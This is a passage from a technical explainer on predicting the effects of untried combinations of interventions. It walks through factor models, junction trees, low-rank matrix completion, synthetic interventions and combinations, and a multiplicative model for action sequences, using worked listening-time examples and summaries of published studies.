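The products in the fourth row add up to 2.273, and dividing each by this total gives the prediction. Adding the effects in minutes would instead give 46.5 + 41 − 20.5 = 67 minutes, which is impossible if even heavy listeners average 60. Since the factor model predicts a distribution over the three classes, its average can't exceed 60.

The same steps give p(101) ∝ p(100) × p(001) / p(000). The service can therefore work out all eight regimes from six.

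### Groups that form a tree

The argument extends to more actions through a graph with a dot for each action and a line between any two actions that share a factor. The chain gives the graph 1–2–3, where the largest groups of actions with every pair connected are {1, 2} and {2, 3}. A junction tree connects such groups in a tree, so that if two groups share an action, every group on the path between them also contains it. Such a tree exists exactly when every loop of four or more actions has a shortcut, meaning a line between two actions that are not neighbours in the loop. Such graphs are called decomposable.

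For decomposable graphs, Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues prove that two conditions are enough to identify every regime:

- For each factor, the training regimes include every combination of that factor's actions, with all other actions at baseline.
- The training regimes and the target regime have the same support, meaning the same set of possible values of x.

The calculation starts at the outer groups of the tree and works inwards. Each group passes a ratio to the next one. The numerator is the density when the group's own actions, and those of all groups further out, have their target settings. The denominator is the density when only the actions shared with the next group have their target settings. The result is the product of the group densities divided by the product of the overlap densities.

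One of their examples has eight on/off actions and seven factors, for the pairs 12, 23, 25, 34, 46, 67 and 48. Write p₁₂ for the density when only actions 1 and 2 are on, and so on. With all eight actions on, the density is

p ∝ (p₁₂ × p₂₃ × p₂₅ × p₃₄ × p₄₆ × p₆₇ × p₄₈) / (p₂² × p₃ × p₄² × p₆).

This formula uses 11 training regimes. The baseline, the eight single actions and the seven pairs (16 regimes in total) are enough to identify all 256.

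If no two actions share a factor, the overlaps are empty and the baseline density takes their place. The prediction is then the baseline density multiplied by one ratio, pᵢ/p₀, for each action that is on. With ten actions, 11 regimes identify all 1,024. Assuming that effects add would also require 11, but the two assumptions generally give different predictions. Errors in the ratios also multiply, so if an analyst overestimates each of ten ratios by 10% at some value of x, their product will be about 2.6 times too large there.

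### Why the regimes need common support

The formulas divide by densities, so they are undefined where a denominator is zero. For example, a gene may always be active to some degree in untreated cells, while a knockout reduces its activity to exactly zero. The baseline density at zero activity is then zero, so we can't calculate the ratio of the two densities there.

*Causal Density Functions* (2026) represents an intervention by the ratio of its density to the baseline density. The paper states that this requires any event with zero probability at baseline to have zero probability under the intervention too. Setting a continuous variable to one exact value violates this condition, because that value has zero probability at baseline. An intervention that only shifts the variable's distribution may satisfy it.

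Even if every value is possible in every regime, some may be too rare to measure well. If a value of x occurs in one cell in a thousand at baseline, a sample of 500 baseline cells has about a 61% chance of missing it. *Causal Density Functions* reports that, in tests on synthetic and real data, a simple estimator that estimates the two densities separately failed substantially when the distributions overlapped weakly.

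*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2025) studies the formula for actions that share no factors, with images in place of measurements. Each distribution consists of images with one object at a particular location, and the aim is to combine the distributions to generate images with several objects. The formula can't work on the exact distributions, because an image with two objects has zero probability under each of them. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, avoid the zeros by working with noisy images, in which any pixel value is possible.

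Whether the method then works depends on the baseline. When Bradley and colleagues used an empty scene, each ratio depended mostly on the pixels around one location, and the method could place several objects correctly. The results got worse as they tried to add more objects, up to nine, because objects can block or cast shadows on one another. When the baseline was a scene with one object at a random location, the method failed entirely and often produced no objects. Adding noise had dealt with the zeros in both cases, but only the empty scene made the distributions split approximately into separate factors.

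### Solving for the exponents

The junction-tree method can require more data than necessary when the graph isn't decomposable. Suppose four actions form a square, with a factor for each side. To apply the method, we first add a diagonal, which gives two groups of three actions. We then need all eight combinations within each group, which together make up 12 of the 16 regimes. But nine are enough: the baseline, the four single actions and the four pairs that share a factor.

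A second theorem by Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues finds such savings. It looks for a formula of the form

p(s*) ∝ p(s¹)^q₁ × p(s²)^q₂ × … × p(sᵗ)^q_t,

where s* is the target, s¹ to sᵗ are the training regimes and the q's are exponents. In the chain, the exponents were +1 for 110 and 011, and −1 for 010. The theorem treats each factor at each setting of its actions as a separate unknown symbol. For the formula to hold, all the symbols that do not belong to the target must cancel. So, for each factor and each setting, we add up the exponents of the training regimes with that setting. The total must be 1 if the target has the same setting and 0 otherwise. This is a system of linear equations, equivalent to applying the earlier linear-combination test to log densities.

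Consider a triangle, in which every pair of three actions shares a factor:

p(x; s₁, s₂, s₃) ∝ f₁(x; s₁, s₂) × f₂(x; s₂, s₃) × f₃(x; s₁, s₃).

The linear system has a solution with seven of the eight regimes, but the junction-tree method needs all eight because it puts all three actions in one group here.

| Training regime | Exponent | Setting in f₁ | Setting in f₂ | Setting in f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
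| 000 | +1 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 100 | −1 | 10 | 00 | 10 |
| 010 | −1 | 01 | 10 | 00 |
| 001 | −1 | 00 | 01 | 01 |
| 110 | +1 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 101 | +1 | 10 | 01 | 11 |
| 011 | +1 | 01 | 11 | 01 |

In the f₁ column, for example, 00 appears once with +1 and once with −1, so it cancels. The same happens with 10 and 01. Only 11 remains, and that is the setting in the target. The other two columns work the same way, so

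p(111) ∝ p(000) × p(110) × p(101) × p(011) / [p(100) × p(010) × p(001)].

The signs of the exponents match those in the earlier calculation for three actions without a three-way interaction, which gave 19 minutes. All seven regimes are necessary. Without regime 110, for instance, f₁(11) would appear nowhere in the data and could not be inferred from the other regimes.

The theorem also covers cases where each action has its own factor but can take many settings. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) study this case for attributes of images and texts, such as the type of bird in a picture and the background. They show that the linear condition is sufficient and necessary, assuming that every value of x is possible for every combination of attributes.

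They also show that if m attributes each take d values, 2c(md + d log d) randomly chosen training combinations determine all dᵐ combinations with probability above 1 − 1/c, provided d is large enough. For ten attributes with 100 values each, about 58,000 random combinations would give a 95% chance of determining all 10²⁰, if 100 values are enough for the theorem to apply.

Mahajan and colleagues tested the assumption on real data by removing one combination of attributes at a time from the training set. Their method predicts attributes from the image or text, which is the reverse of our task. On CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, accuracy for the worst-performing combination averaged 82%, compared with 39% for ordinary training and 68% for the best alternative. On NICO++, an image dataset with 360 combinations, the improvement over the best alternative was much smaller, from 37% to 40%.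 So the assumption can be useful even for photographs, where it is unlikely to hold exactly, but how much it helps varies a lot.

### Causal graphs in which actions have separate targets

A causal graph provides factors if each action changes a different part of it. Suppose that traffic in a city affects air quality, which in turn affects respiratory health, and that there are no hidden common causes. Then

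p(traffic, air, health) = p(traffic) × p(air | traffic) × p(health | air).

Each term is a mechanism that describes how one variable responds to its direct causes. An action on one mechanism replaces that term and leaves the others unchanged. *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions* (Mascaro and Castelletti, 2023) states this invariance for graphs without loops or hidden common causes.

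Suppose the city has tried a toll, which changes only p(traffic), and free face masks, which change only p(health | air), but never both. To predict their joint effect, we can take p(traffic) from the toll period, p(health | air) from the mask period, and p(air | traffic) from either. We don't need data from a period with neither. However, the mask period must include some days with air as clean as the toll would make it, or we won't know how health responds at those pollution levels.

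The linear system for the exponents has no solution in this example unless we add the baseline to the training regimes. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues show that their condition is necessary, apart from exceptional coincidences, for formulas that multiply powers of whole densities. They do not claim that no other kind of formula could work. The city example uses another kind, which takes separate conditional distributions from each regime. This requires knowing which variables, as well as which actions, each factor involves.

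#### Two actions on the same mechanism

Mascaro and Castelletti give an example of a policy with more than one target. A rule that requires cars to have particulate filters keeps some cars off the road and makes the rest cleaner, so it changes both p(traffic) and p(air | traffic).

The filter rule and the toll both act on traffic. Suppose there are 1,000 cars a day with neither policy, the toll alone removes 300 and the filter rule alone removes 200. If the city adopts both and the filter rule affects only drivers whom the toll would have deterred, 700 cars remain. If the two policies affect entirely different drivers, 500 remain. The data on the separate policies fit either case, because the traffic factor now depends on both actions and nobody has observed it under both. We therefore can't predict the amount of traffic, but we can still predict air quality for any given amount, since only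 the filter rule changes how air quality depends on traffic.

Bradley and colleagues found a similar problem in image generation. Combining "photo of a dog" with "photo of a horse" gave strange results because both descriptions determine the subject of the picture. Combining the dog description with "photo, with red hat" worked.

#### One action on several mechanisms

The joint effect of two actions can be identifiable even when one of them has several targets. The filter rule and the masks, for example, have no target in common, so their joint effect is identifiable. But an analyst who believes that the filter rule affects only traffic might take p(air | traffic) from the mask period, when cars had no filters, and predict air that is too dirty. The formula p(filters) × p(masks) / p(baseline) avoids this mistake. It requires baseline data but not a list of each action's targets, as long as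 the two actions share none.

Two actions are also more likely to share a target when each has more targets. In a system with ten mechanisms, if each action changes one mechanism at random, the chance that both change the same one is 10%. If each changes three, the chance that they share at least one is 71%.

#### Hidden common causes

Kekić and colleagues offer a way to deal with hidden causes that influence both an action variable and the outcome. They allow each action variable to have its own hidden cause and assume that the contributions of these pairs to the outcome add up. For two action variables, this gives

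E[Y | do(a₁, a₂)] = E[Y | do(a₁), a₂] + E[Y | a₁, do(a₂)] − E[Y | a₁, a₂].

In the first term on the right, an experimenter sets the first variable to a₁, and we average over units whose second variable happened to equal a₂. The second term swaps the variables' roles, and the last uses only observational data. The subtraction removes the distortion due to the hidden causes. Each contribution can be a complicated function, but the two pairs must not interact in the outcome. The method also requires common support, which here means that the same combinations of values are possible in all regimes.

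### Tests on protein and gene networks

Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues tested the factor model on two biological networks. The first comes from experiments in which Sachs and colleagues measured 11 proteins and lipids in human immune cells. The four on/off actions were chemical reagents, each acting on one protein. The training data covered the baseline and each action alone, and the test covered the remaining 11 combinations. The second, from the DREAM challenges, simulates ten genes of the bacterium *E. coli*, with one action per gene. The training data again covered the baseline and each action alone, for a total of 11 regimes, and the test covered all 45 pairs.

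Neither source provided the joint data needed for the test, so the team simulated them. For each network, they fitted two simulators to the available data, one based on a causal graph and the other on a factor model, and treated each in turn as the truth. They generated 100 artificial outcomes, each a noisy function of a random weighted sum of the measurements. They trained the models on 5,000 simulated samples from the baseline and 500 from each single action.

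The comparison included two main versions of the factor model. The direct version estimates the factors with neural networks, generates measurements for the target regime and predicts the outcome from them. The reweighting version takes outcomes from the training regimes and gives more weight to units whose measurements would be common in the target regime. A third version, which refits the outcome model for each target, did worse than both on the Sachs network and was too slow for DREAM. The alternatives were a causal-graph model and XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. XGBoost predicted the outcome directly from the list of actions, without using the measurements or any assumed structure.

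The table shows the average squared error, scaled by the variance of the outcome, so lower is better.

| Network and simulator | Boosted trees | Causal-graph model | Factor model, direct | Factor model, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sachs, causal graph | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.051 |
| Sachs, factor model | 0.414 | 0.408 | 0.168 | 0.111 |
| DREAM, causal graph | 0.025 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.107 |
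| DREAM, factor model | 0.174 | 1.337 | 0.185 | 0.769 |

The factor model succeeded most clearly on the Sachs network when the simulator was also a factor model. Both versions of the model had much lower errors than the boosted trees and ranked the untried regimes better, with average rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.82 compared with 0.70.

When a causal graph generated the Sachs data, however, the boosted trees beat both versions of the factor model. The factorisation was correct, because the team had derived it from the same graph. The target regimes were also identifiable, so the problem must have been in estimating the factors from limited data. The causal-graph model did best, but it had the advantage of assuming exactly the same form as the simulator, including the shape of the noise.

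On DREAM, the boosted trees did about as well as the direct factor model under both simulators, with rank correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. Bravo-Hermsdorff and colleagues explain that, with so few training regimes, the boosted trees behaved almost exactly like linear regression, which adds up the effects of the single actions. The actions' effects on the outcome were closer to additive in DREAM than in the Sachs network, so adding them worked well.

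The reweighting version did badly on DREAM. The team suggests that reducing a gene's activity may have shifted the distributions so much that they barely overlapped. If so, this is an example of the support problem, because a few unusual units would receive most of the weight.

These tests can't show whether real joint interventions in cells follow the factor model, because both simulators are built on a factorisation in which each action has its own target. The Sachs data provide some indirect evidence for separate targets. *Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (2019) compared a method that takes the reagents' stated targets as given with one that also looks for unintended targets. The two performed similarly, which suggests that the reagents may have had no off-target effects, as the original experimenters intended. But the experiments did not cover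 every combination of the four reagents, so they don't show whether the targets stay separate when several reagents act at once.

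## Sharing information across units with low-rank models

The methods described so far mostly predict an average over all units. A music service may want a separate prediction for each user, but each user has received only a few of the possible regimes. Low-rank models predict a user's response to the remaining regimes by assuming that each user behaves like a mixture of other users.

### A table with most cells empty

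Imagine a table with a row for each unit and a column for each regime, where each cell holds that unit's average outcome under that regime. Most cells are empty. A low-rank model assumes that the outcome for unit n under regime a is

m(n, a) = u₁(n)w₁(a) + … + u_r(n)w_r(a),

where r is small. Each of the r terms is a hidden component, such as an interest in podcasts. The u's measure how much of each component a unit has, and the w's measure how strongly a regime brings it out. The smallest r that reproduces the table is its rank. Nobody has to name the components or measure them directly.

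Here is the smallest example, in minutes of listening per day.

| | Baseline | A |
|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 10 | 20 |
| User 2 | 15 | ? |

If the table has rank one, its rows are proportional. User 2 listens 1.5 times as long as user 1 at baseline (15 minutes versus 10), so the missing cell, user 2's time with A, is 1.5 × 20 = 30 minutes. If A instead added 10 minutes for everyone, the missing cell would be 25 minutes and the table would have rank two. The three known cells fit either rule, so the choice of rank is an assumption.

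We have some reason to expect low rank in practice. In *mRSC* (2019), outcomes depend on hidden characteristics through a well-behaved function, and the table is approximately low-rank if those characteristics stay within a bounded range. But the bound on the rank grows as the approximation gets closer, and it grows faster with more hidden characteristics, so the rank may not be small.

### When the known cells are not enough

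The rank-one formula divides by user 1's baseline, called the pivot, so it fails if the pivot is zero. Suppose both users listen for 0 minutes at baseline and user 1 listens for 20 under A. Any value in the missing cell then gives a rank-one table, because two zero baselines don't determine a ratio between the users. A pivot near zero is almost as bad, because a small error in it can change the prediction greatly. If the pivot is 1 and the other known cells are 2 and 15, the prediction is again 30, but if sampling error lowers the pivot to 0.5, the prediction doubles to 60.

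Higher ranks require more shared columns. Suppose the following table has rank two.

| | Baseline | A | B | A with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 10 | 20 | 30 | |
| User 2 | 20 | 20 | 25 | |
| User 3 | 20 | 30 | | |

The rows for users 1 and 2 aren't proportional, so user 3's row must be a weighted sum of theirs. The weights have to satisfy 10w₁ + 20w₂ = 20 and 20w₁ + 20w₂ = 30, which gives w₁ = 1 and w₂ = ½. User 3 should therefore listen for 30 + 12.5 = 42.5 minutes under B.

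If we knew only user 3's baseline, the weights 2 and 0 would fit as well as 0 and 1, but they would predict 60 for B instead of 25. We need at least as many shared columns as the rank, and they must provide different information, so adding a regime that doubled everyone's baseline would not help.

The method can't fill in the last column, because that column has no observed outcomes. Rank two implies that user 3's outcome under A with B equals user 1's plus half of user 2's, but those two outcomes could be anything. *Optimal Transfer Learning for Missing Not-at-Random Matrix Completion* (Jalan, Jedra and colleagues, 2025) notes that estimation is impossible without side information when entire rows and columns are missing. The paper takes that information from a second table with related hidden components.

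A low-rank model across units lets us use outcomes from units that received a regime to predict outcomes for units that did not. It can't predict outcomes under a regime that no unit received unless we also assume something about how outcomes under different regimes are related.

### Synthetic interventions

Classical completion methods often assume that the empty cells are scattered at random. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) points out that in data that follow units over time, the empty cells tend to form contiguous blocks because of when treatments start.

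*Synthetic Interventions* (Agarwal, Shah and Shen, 2020) handles such data by extending synthetic control, which uses a weighted combination of untreated units to estimate how a treated unit would have fared without treatment. Suppose a shop wants to know how one group of customers would respond to a 30% discount that only other groups, the donors, have received. The analyst regresses the group's past full-price outcomes on those of the donors and applies the resulting weights to the donors' outcomes under the discount. Each day at full price acts as a separate shared column, so a single common regime can be enough.

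Agarwal and colleagues use principal component regression, which discards the smaller components of the donors' data because they are probably mostly noise.

The weights carry over only if each group has the same hidden components at full price and under the discount. *Causal Inference Using Factor Models* (2026) identifies this as a restriction and proposes a more flexible model in which treatment can change the components. The donors must also vary enough that some weighted sum of their components matches the target group's.

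The full-price data must also reveal every component that matters under the discount. If sensitivity to price has no effect on behaviour at full price, those data can't show which donors share the target group's sensitivity. Agarwal and colleagues provide a statistical test that checks whether the donors' outcomes under the discount vary in directions absent at full price, by more than noise would explain.

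In return, the method tolerates some hidden confounding. The choice of who gets the discount may depend on the hidden components, as long as it is unrelated to the remaining noise in the outcomes.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on an e-commerce company's experiment. The company had divided its customers into 25 groups of about 10,000 by past engagement and randomised discounts of 0%, 10%, 30% and 50% within each group, making 100 small experiments of eight days each. The method used the full-price data from all 25 groups but the data on each discount from only eight or nine, so it predicted 50 of the experiments from the other 50.

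For each discount, the method's median squared error was 1% or 2% of the error from a simple average of the donors' outcomes. The simple average was a weak baseline because the company had formed the groups to differ in engagement. Still, the method recovered the missing half of the experiment very accurately.

It did less well at predicting COVID-19 deaths in 27 countries under the restrictions each had actually adopted. Compared with the simple average, the median reduction in squared error was 46% for low restrictions on mobility, 80% for moderate ones and 8% for severe ones. The team attributes the 8% figure to deaths being low in every country with severe restrictions, which left little variation to predict.

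In both studies, some units had received every regime of interest. If no group had received a 40% discount, the method could not have predicted its effect, because it treats the discounts as labels.

### Synthetic Combinations

*Synthetic Combinations* adds the missing structure across columns. For p actions that are each on or off, it assumes that each user's outcomes follow an interaction expansion with at most s nonzero terms. It also assumes that the coefficient table, with a row for each user and a column for each term, has rank r. The nonzero terms can differ between users, and the analyst doesn't need to know which they are.

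The method works in two stages:

1. For each donor, meaning a user with data on many varied combinations, fit the expansion by lasso. This is a regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets most of them to zero. The fitted expansion predicts the donor's outcome under every combination, including those that nobody has received.
2. For each other user, regress the observed outcomes on the donors' predicted outcomes for the same combinations. Then apply the resulting weights to the donors' predictions for the target combination.

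If A and B don't interact for users 1 and 2 in the three-user table, those users' outcomes under A with B are 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 and 20 + 25 − 20 = 25. User 3's weights are still 1 and ½, so the prediction is 40 + ½ × 25 = 52.5 minutes.

Like any interaction expansion, the first stage generally misses an interaction between actions that no donor has received together, and the second stage carries the error over to the other users. In practice, the paper recommends choosing donors whose lasso models predict well on held-out data, but this check can't detect such an interaction either.

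#### How much data it needs

Using both kinds of structure helps because only the donors need enough data to fit an expansion. The table compares how the required number of observations grows with the number of users N. The last column gives this number for 10,000 users, 30 actions and 20 nonzero terms, ignoring constants, logarithms and the dependence on rank.

| Method | Growth | Example |
|---|---|---|
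| Separate lasso for each user | N × s²p | 120 million |
| Matrix completion | poly(r) × (N + 2^p) | 1.07 billion |
| Synthetic Combinations | poly(r) × (N + s²p) | 22,000 |

Here poly(r) stands for some power of the rank. The figures in the last column show relative growth and are far too low to use as sample sizes. The theory requires about r⁴/δ⁴ observations for each user who isn't a donor, where δ is the desired error. Raising the rank from 3 to 10 increases r⁴ from 81 to 10,000, and halving the error multiplies the requirement by 16.

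#### The proposed experiment

The paper also proposes an experiment that meets the method's conditions with high probability. The experimenter picks donors at random and gives them all the same large random set of combinations. The number of donors grows roughly as r log(rs), and the size of the set grows as r³s²p/δ². The remaining units all receive the same smaller random set. The guarantee requires the hidden components to be comparable in size, since a very weak component is hard to distinguish from noise.

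The experimenter would need to know r and s in advance. The paper suggests adding donors and observations until the estimates of r and s stabilize, but leaves analyzing this procedure to future work.

Each user must also try many combinations, and the model doesn't account for lasting effects of earlier ones. This setup may be reasonable for film recommendations or for a trial in which patients switch treatments after a recovery period, but it isn't possible for a treatment that a patient can have only once.

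#### Simulations and film ratings

In simulations with 100 users, 10 to 15 actions and rank 3, Synthetic Combinations had lower errors than separate lassos and two matrix completion methods as the number of actions grew, even though the completion methods were given the true rank. Its errors were lower still when the data came from the proposed experiment instead of from users who mostly reported strong likes and dislikes.

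The test on real data used 854 people's ratings, from 1 to 5, of 29,516 sets of five films. The sets were drawn from 12,549 films. The models trained on 80% of each person's ratings and predicted the rest.

| Method | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Synthetic Combinations | 0.30 ± 0.03 |
| SoftImpute (matrix completion) | 0.38 ± 0.02 |
| IterativeSVD (matrix completion) | 0.38 ± 0.02 |
| Separate lasso for each user | 0.43 ± 0.05 |

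On average, 8.7% of the coefficients in the donors' fitted expansions were nonzero, and the ratings table was approximately low-rank, so both assumptions look plausible here. However, the paper gives the donors' mean squared error as 0.22, which would be a root-mean-square error of 0.47. It would be odd for the donors' error to be so much higher than the overall figure of 0.30, so either the 0.22 or the 0.30 may be mislabelled.

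The study is also only a partial test of extrapolation. It doesn't report errors separately for sets that nobody had rated in the training data. And people may rate a set by roughly averaging its films, in which case there would be few interactions between films for a model to get wrong.

### Whole blocks of missing combinations

We can also put one action in the rows of the table, instead of units, and another in the columns, and fill each cell with the average outcome over all users. In the original listening example, assuming this table has rank one amounts to the earlier multiplicative rule, which predicts 60 minutes for A with B. A low-rank model can therefore predict the outcome of a combination that nobody received, if we assume that this table has low rank.

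Larger tables can have higher ranks. Suppose a service has ten possible promotions and ten possible messages, and the table of pairs has rank two. The service tries two of the promotions with every message, and two of the messages with every promotion. This fills 36 of the 100 cells and leaves a block of 64 empty. Let M₁₁ be the two-by-two block where the fully tried rows and columns cross, M₁₂ the rest of those rows and M₂₁ the rest of those columns. The missing block is

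M₂₂ = M₂₁ M₁₁⁻¹ M₁₂.

This is the rank-one formula with a block as the pivot. M₁₁ must be invertible, just as the single pivot had to be nonzero.

*Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift* (Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang, 2023) studies this pattern for models that learn one list of numbers, f(x), for each row item and another, g(y), for each column item, then predict the outcome by multiplying the lists term by term and adding the products. Its central condition is that every component that matters in the missing block must also be present strongly enough in M₁₁.

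Two of the paper's examples show why this matters. With the values scaled to minutes, suppose every cell in the three known blocks is 10. The missing block might also be 10 throughout, or it might be 20 throughout because of an extra component that is present only in the less-tried promotions and the less-tried messages. Each known cell involves at least one well-tried item, so the extra component adds nothing to the known blocks. The two cases therefore produce identical training data, and only the condition on M₁₁ rules out the second.

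Even if the condition holds, training may not find the right answer when the model has more components than the truth. Suppose the true value is 10 in every cell, which needs only one component, but the analyst allows the model two. The model can use the extra component to fit the known blocks perfectly and still predict 20 for every missing cell.

Simchowitz and colleagues propose training in two stages to prevent this. They first fit a model with more components than necessary and measure how much each contributes within M₁₁. They then drop the components that contribute little and train a smaller model to match both the data and the reduced model's predictions in M₁₁. In the example, the invented component contributes nothing within M₁₁, so this procedure removes it.

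They also relax the requirement of exact low rank. Earlier guarantees for this kind of missing data required either an exactly low-rank table or a sharp drop in the sizes of successive components, but in real data the sizes often decline gradually. Suppose the size of the i-th component falls at least as fast as 1/i^(1+γ). With enough data and components, the error of the two-stage method goes to zero for any positive γ. Their guarantee for ordinary training requires γ above 3 and that none of the learned components be too weak.

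#### Familiar parts in new combinations

*Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) extends the low-rank approach to robots trained from demonstrations, treating an unseen goal as a new combination of familiar parts. For each new goal, the method retrieves a training example, called an anchor, and computes how the new situation differs from it. The anchor and a similar difference may both have occurred in training, though not together. A low-rank model combines them to choose the robot's movements.

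On five simulated tasks, the robots succeeded with unseen goals 79% of the time, 2.63 times the rate of a standard policy and 1.36 times that of the best alternative. On two tasks with real robots, the success rate was 32 percentage points higher than the standard policy's.

This approach requires subtracting one situation from another, which makes sense for positions and for numerical descriptions of images, but not for action labels like "message" and "podcast promotion". To use it, a service would first have to describe its actions by numbers whose differences mean something.

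### Adding effects over time

A column in the table can also represent a sequence of actions, but synthetic interventions would then need a separate group of donors for every sequence. In the earlier example, with five options at each of 20 steps, that would be 5^20 groups. The donors' sequences also couldn't depend on how the donors behaved along the way.

Agarwal, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Blips*, avoid both problems by assuming that, for each unit, the effects of actions at different times add up. Suppose the service wants to predict a user's listening at the end of two weeks with A in the first and B in the second. The calculation uses three groups of donors:

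- Users who received no action in either week provide the baseline.
- Users who received nothing and then B provide the effect of B in the second week, after we subtract their baseline.
- Users who received A and then anything at all provide the effect of A in the first week, after we subtract their baseline and the effect of whatever they received in the second week.

At each stage, the low-rank structure lets us transfer the results to users outside the group, as in synthetic interventions. We then predict a user's outcome by adding the two effects to their baseline. This works even if nobody has received A followed by B, and even if the service chooses the second action in response to the user's behaviour in the first week.

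The number of donor groups now grows with the number of options times the number of steps, which is 100 in the larger example. If an action's effect depends only on how long ago it happened, the number of groups grows only with the number of options, which is five in this example.

The team applied the method to public loans and insurance for Korean exporters. The best estimated timing, whether early, late or spread out, depended on the type of support. The data can't confirm these estimates directly, because each firm went through only one sequence. The estimates also rely on the assumption that the effects of support in different periods add up. If one type of support works only after another, for example, the predicted effect of the sequence will be wrong no matter how many donors there are.

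## A product model for sequences of actions and the data that identify it

When effects add over time, an earlier action can't change what a later one does. Yu and colleagues remove this restriction with a model that splits each unit's behaviour into hidden components. Each action multiplies each component by its own number, and the model adds up the components at the end. In their example, an action might be promoting one musician's songs by 10% or demoting another's by 20%.

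### Three numbers per component

The model predicts a unit's next outcome X from its recorded past and the actions it has received, including the current one:

E[X | past, do(actions so far)] = φ₁β₁ψ₁ + φ₂β₂ψ₂ + … + φ_rβ_rψ_r.

As in the low-rank models, r is the number of hidden components. Each component is a product of three numbers:

- φ is a feature of the past, calculated from the unit's earlier outcomes and fixed characteristics. The formula for φ is the same for all units.
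- β is a coefficient that belongs to the unit and stays the same over time.
- ψ is the product of the multipliers of all the actions so far. The baseline has a multiplier of 1, so steps without an action leave ψ unchanged.

Without actions, a component contributes φβ. Suppose a user's two components contribute 3 and 2 hours of listening a week. Action A multiplies them by 2 and 1, and action B by 0.5 and 3. For now, suppose these multipliers don't change with time.

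| | Component 1 | Component 2 | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| A | 3 × 2 = 6 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 8 |
| B | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 7.5 |
| A and B | 3 × 2 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 1 × 3 = 6 | 9 |

Adding the separate effects would give 5 + 3 + 2.5 = 10.5 hours instead of 9. If A and B multiply a component by a and b, the gap is the sum of φβ(a − 1)(b − 1) over the components. Here it is 3 × 1 × (−0.5) + 2 × 0 × 2 = −1.5.

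With a single component, the model is the multiplicative rule from the first listening example. If A changes only component 1 and B changes only component 2, every term in the gap is zero and the effects add. So the model includes both the multiplicative and additive rules as special cases. Once we know what each action does to each component on its own, the model determines the outcome of every combination, including how the actions interact.

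The multipliers describe an action's effect for a given past. An action also changes later outcomes, which enter φ, so its full effect over several weeks includes its influence through those outcomes. To predict more than one step ahead, Yu and colleagues assume normally distributed noise, simulate many possible continuations step by step, and average them.

### How long an effect lasts

An action's multiplier can depend on s, the number of steps since the action. Yu and colleagues offer two time profiles for this dependence, and each component has its own profile.

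In the free profile, the multiplier can take any value at each of the first k steps, from s = 0 to s = k − 1. After that, it keeps its last value. The analyst chooses k.

In the exponential profile, the multiplier is

w₂ρˢ + w₃, with ρ between 0 and 1.

It starts at w₂ + w₃ and approaches w₃. If w₃ is 1, the direct effect wears off, and otherwise the action has a lasting effect.

Suppose A multiplies a component by 2 in the week it happens, by 1.6 a week later and by 1.4 the week after. The drops are 0.4 and 0.2, so the exponential profile has ρ = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, w₂ = 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8 and w₃ = 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. The free profile with k = 3 fits the same three weeks, but its multiplier stays at 1.4 from then on. The two profiles give different multipliers for every later week, so choosing between them is a structural assumption about time.

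Three measurements are enough to identify the exponential profile, but the lasting level is very sensitive to error. If we measured the second multiplier as 1.65 instead of 1.6, ρ would be about 0.71 and w₃ would be 0.775. We would then estimate a lasting decrease of 22.5% instead of a lasting increase of 20%.

### Where the product comes from

Yu and colleagues derive the product from a rule that handles actions one at a time, much as a recurrent network does. Leaving out the timing, let g be a running summary of the actions so far, starting at 1. Each non-baseline action d updates it by

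new g = h₁(g) · h₂(d).

Here h₁ turns the old summary into a list of numbers, h₂ turns the action into a list of the same length, and the dot means we multiply the lists term by term and add the products. The baseline leaves g as it was.

Long lists would let the actions combine in complicated ways. Yu and colleagues use lists of length one for simplicity, so each update multiplies one number by another. If h₁(g) = g, the summary after several updates is the product of all the multipliers.

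They rely on this last condition in their proof without stating it. If h₁(g) = 1 + g, for example, three actions don't generally give a product of three separate terms. Yu and colleagues define the baseline separately. If it had to obey the same formula, the condition would follow, because h₁(g) × h₂(0) can equal g for every g only if h₁(g) is proportional to g.

Choosing length one also removes order effects from the rule. With lists of length two, the update could become p + qg, where p and q depend on the action. If A adds 1 to the summary and B doubles it, then starting from 1, A followed by B gives 4, but B followed by A gives 3. In the product model, actions can only multiply the summary, as B does, and multiplications give the same result in any order.

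### What the two propositions prove

Proposition 1 is one of two in the paper about how general the model is. It assumes that outcomes follow the product rule for actions and split in a similar way into parts for the unit and its past, and it shows that a fixed, finite r is then enough for sequences of any length. This is useful, but because the proposition assumes the product rule, it is not evidence that real effects multiply.

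Proposition 2 shows that, even without the product rule, the formula can approximate essentially any dependence on the past and the actions as closely as we like, provided r is large enough. This holds for a fixed maximum number of steps T when each of D non-baseline actions occurs at most once. The required r grows no faster than a constant times T^(D+1).

The proof does this by using as many components as there are possible sequences. That makes the model as flexible as a full interaction expansion, so it can't predict a missing entry. In the earlier example with four non-baseline actions and 20 steps, the model would need at least 146,001 components. The identification theorem, explained below, requires every unit to spend at least r steps at baseline first, which would take about 2,800 years at one step a week.

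The model can therefore be fully general or identifiable from a realistic amount of data, but not both. Its predictions for new combinations depend on r being small, and Proposition 2 gives no support for that.

Proposition 2 also does not cover hidden differences between units. Its β's are the same for all units, so any two with the same past, characteristics and actions have the same expected outcome.

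### Two versions of the same action

Suppose we know that the two components contribute 3 and 2 hours to the example user's total at baseline, and that A raises the total to 8. The multipliers a₁ and a₂ must satisfy 3a₁ + 2a₂ = 8. The true values, 2 and 1, fit this equation, but so do 1 and 2.5, which give 3 + 5 = 8.

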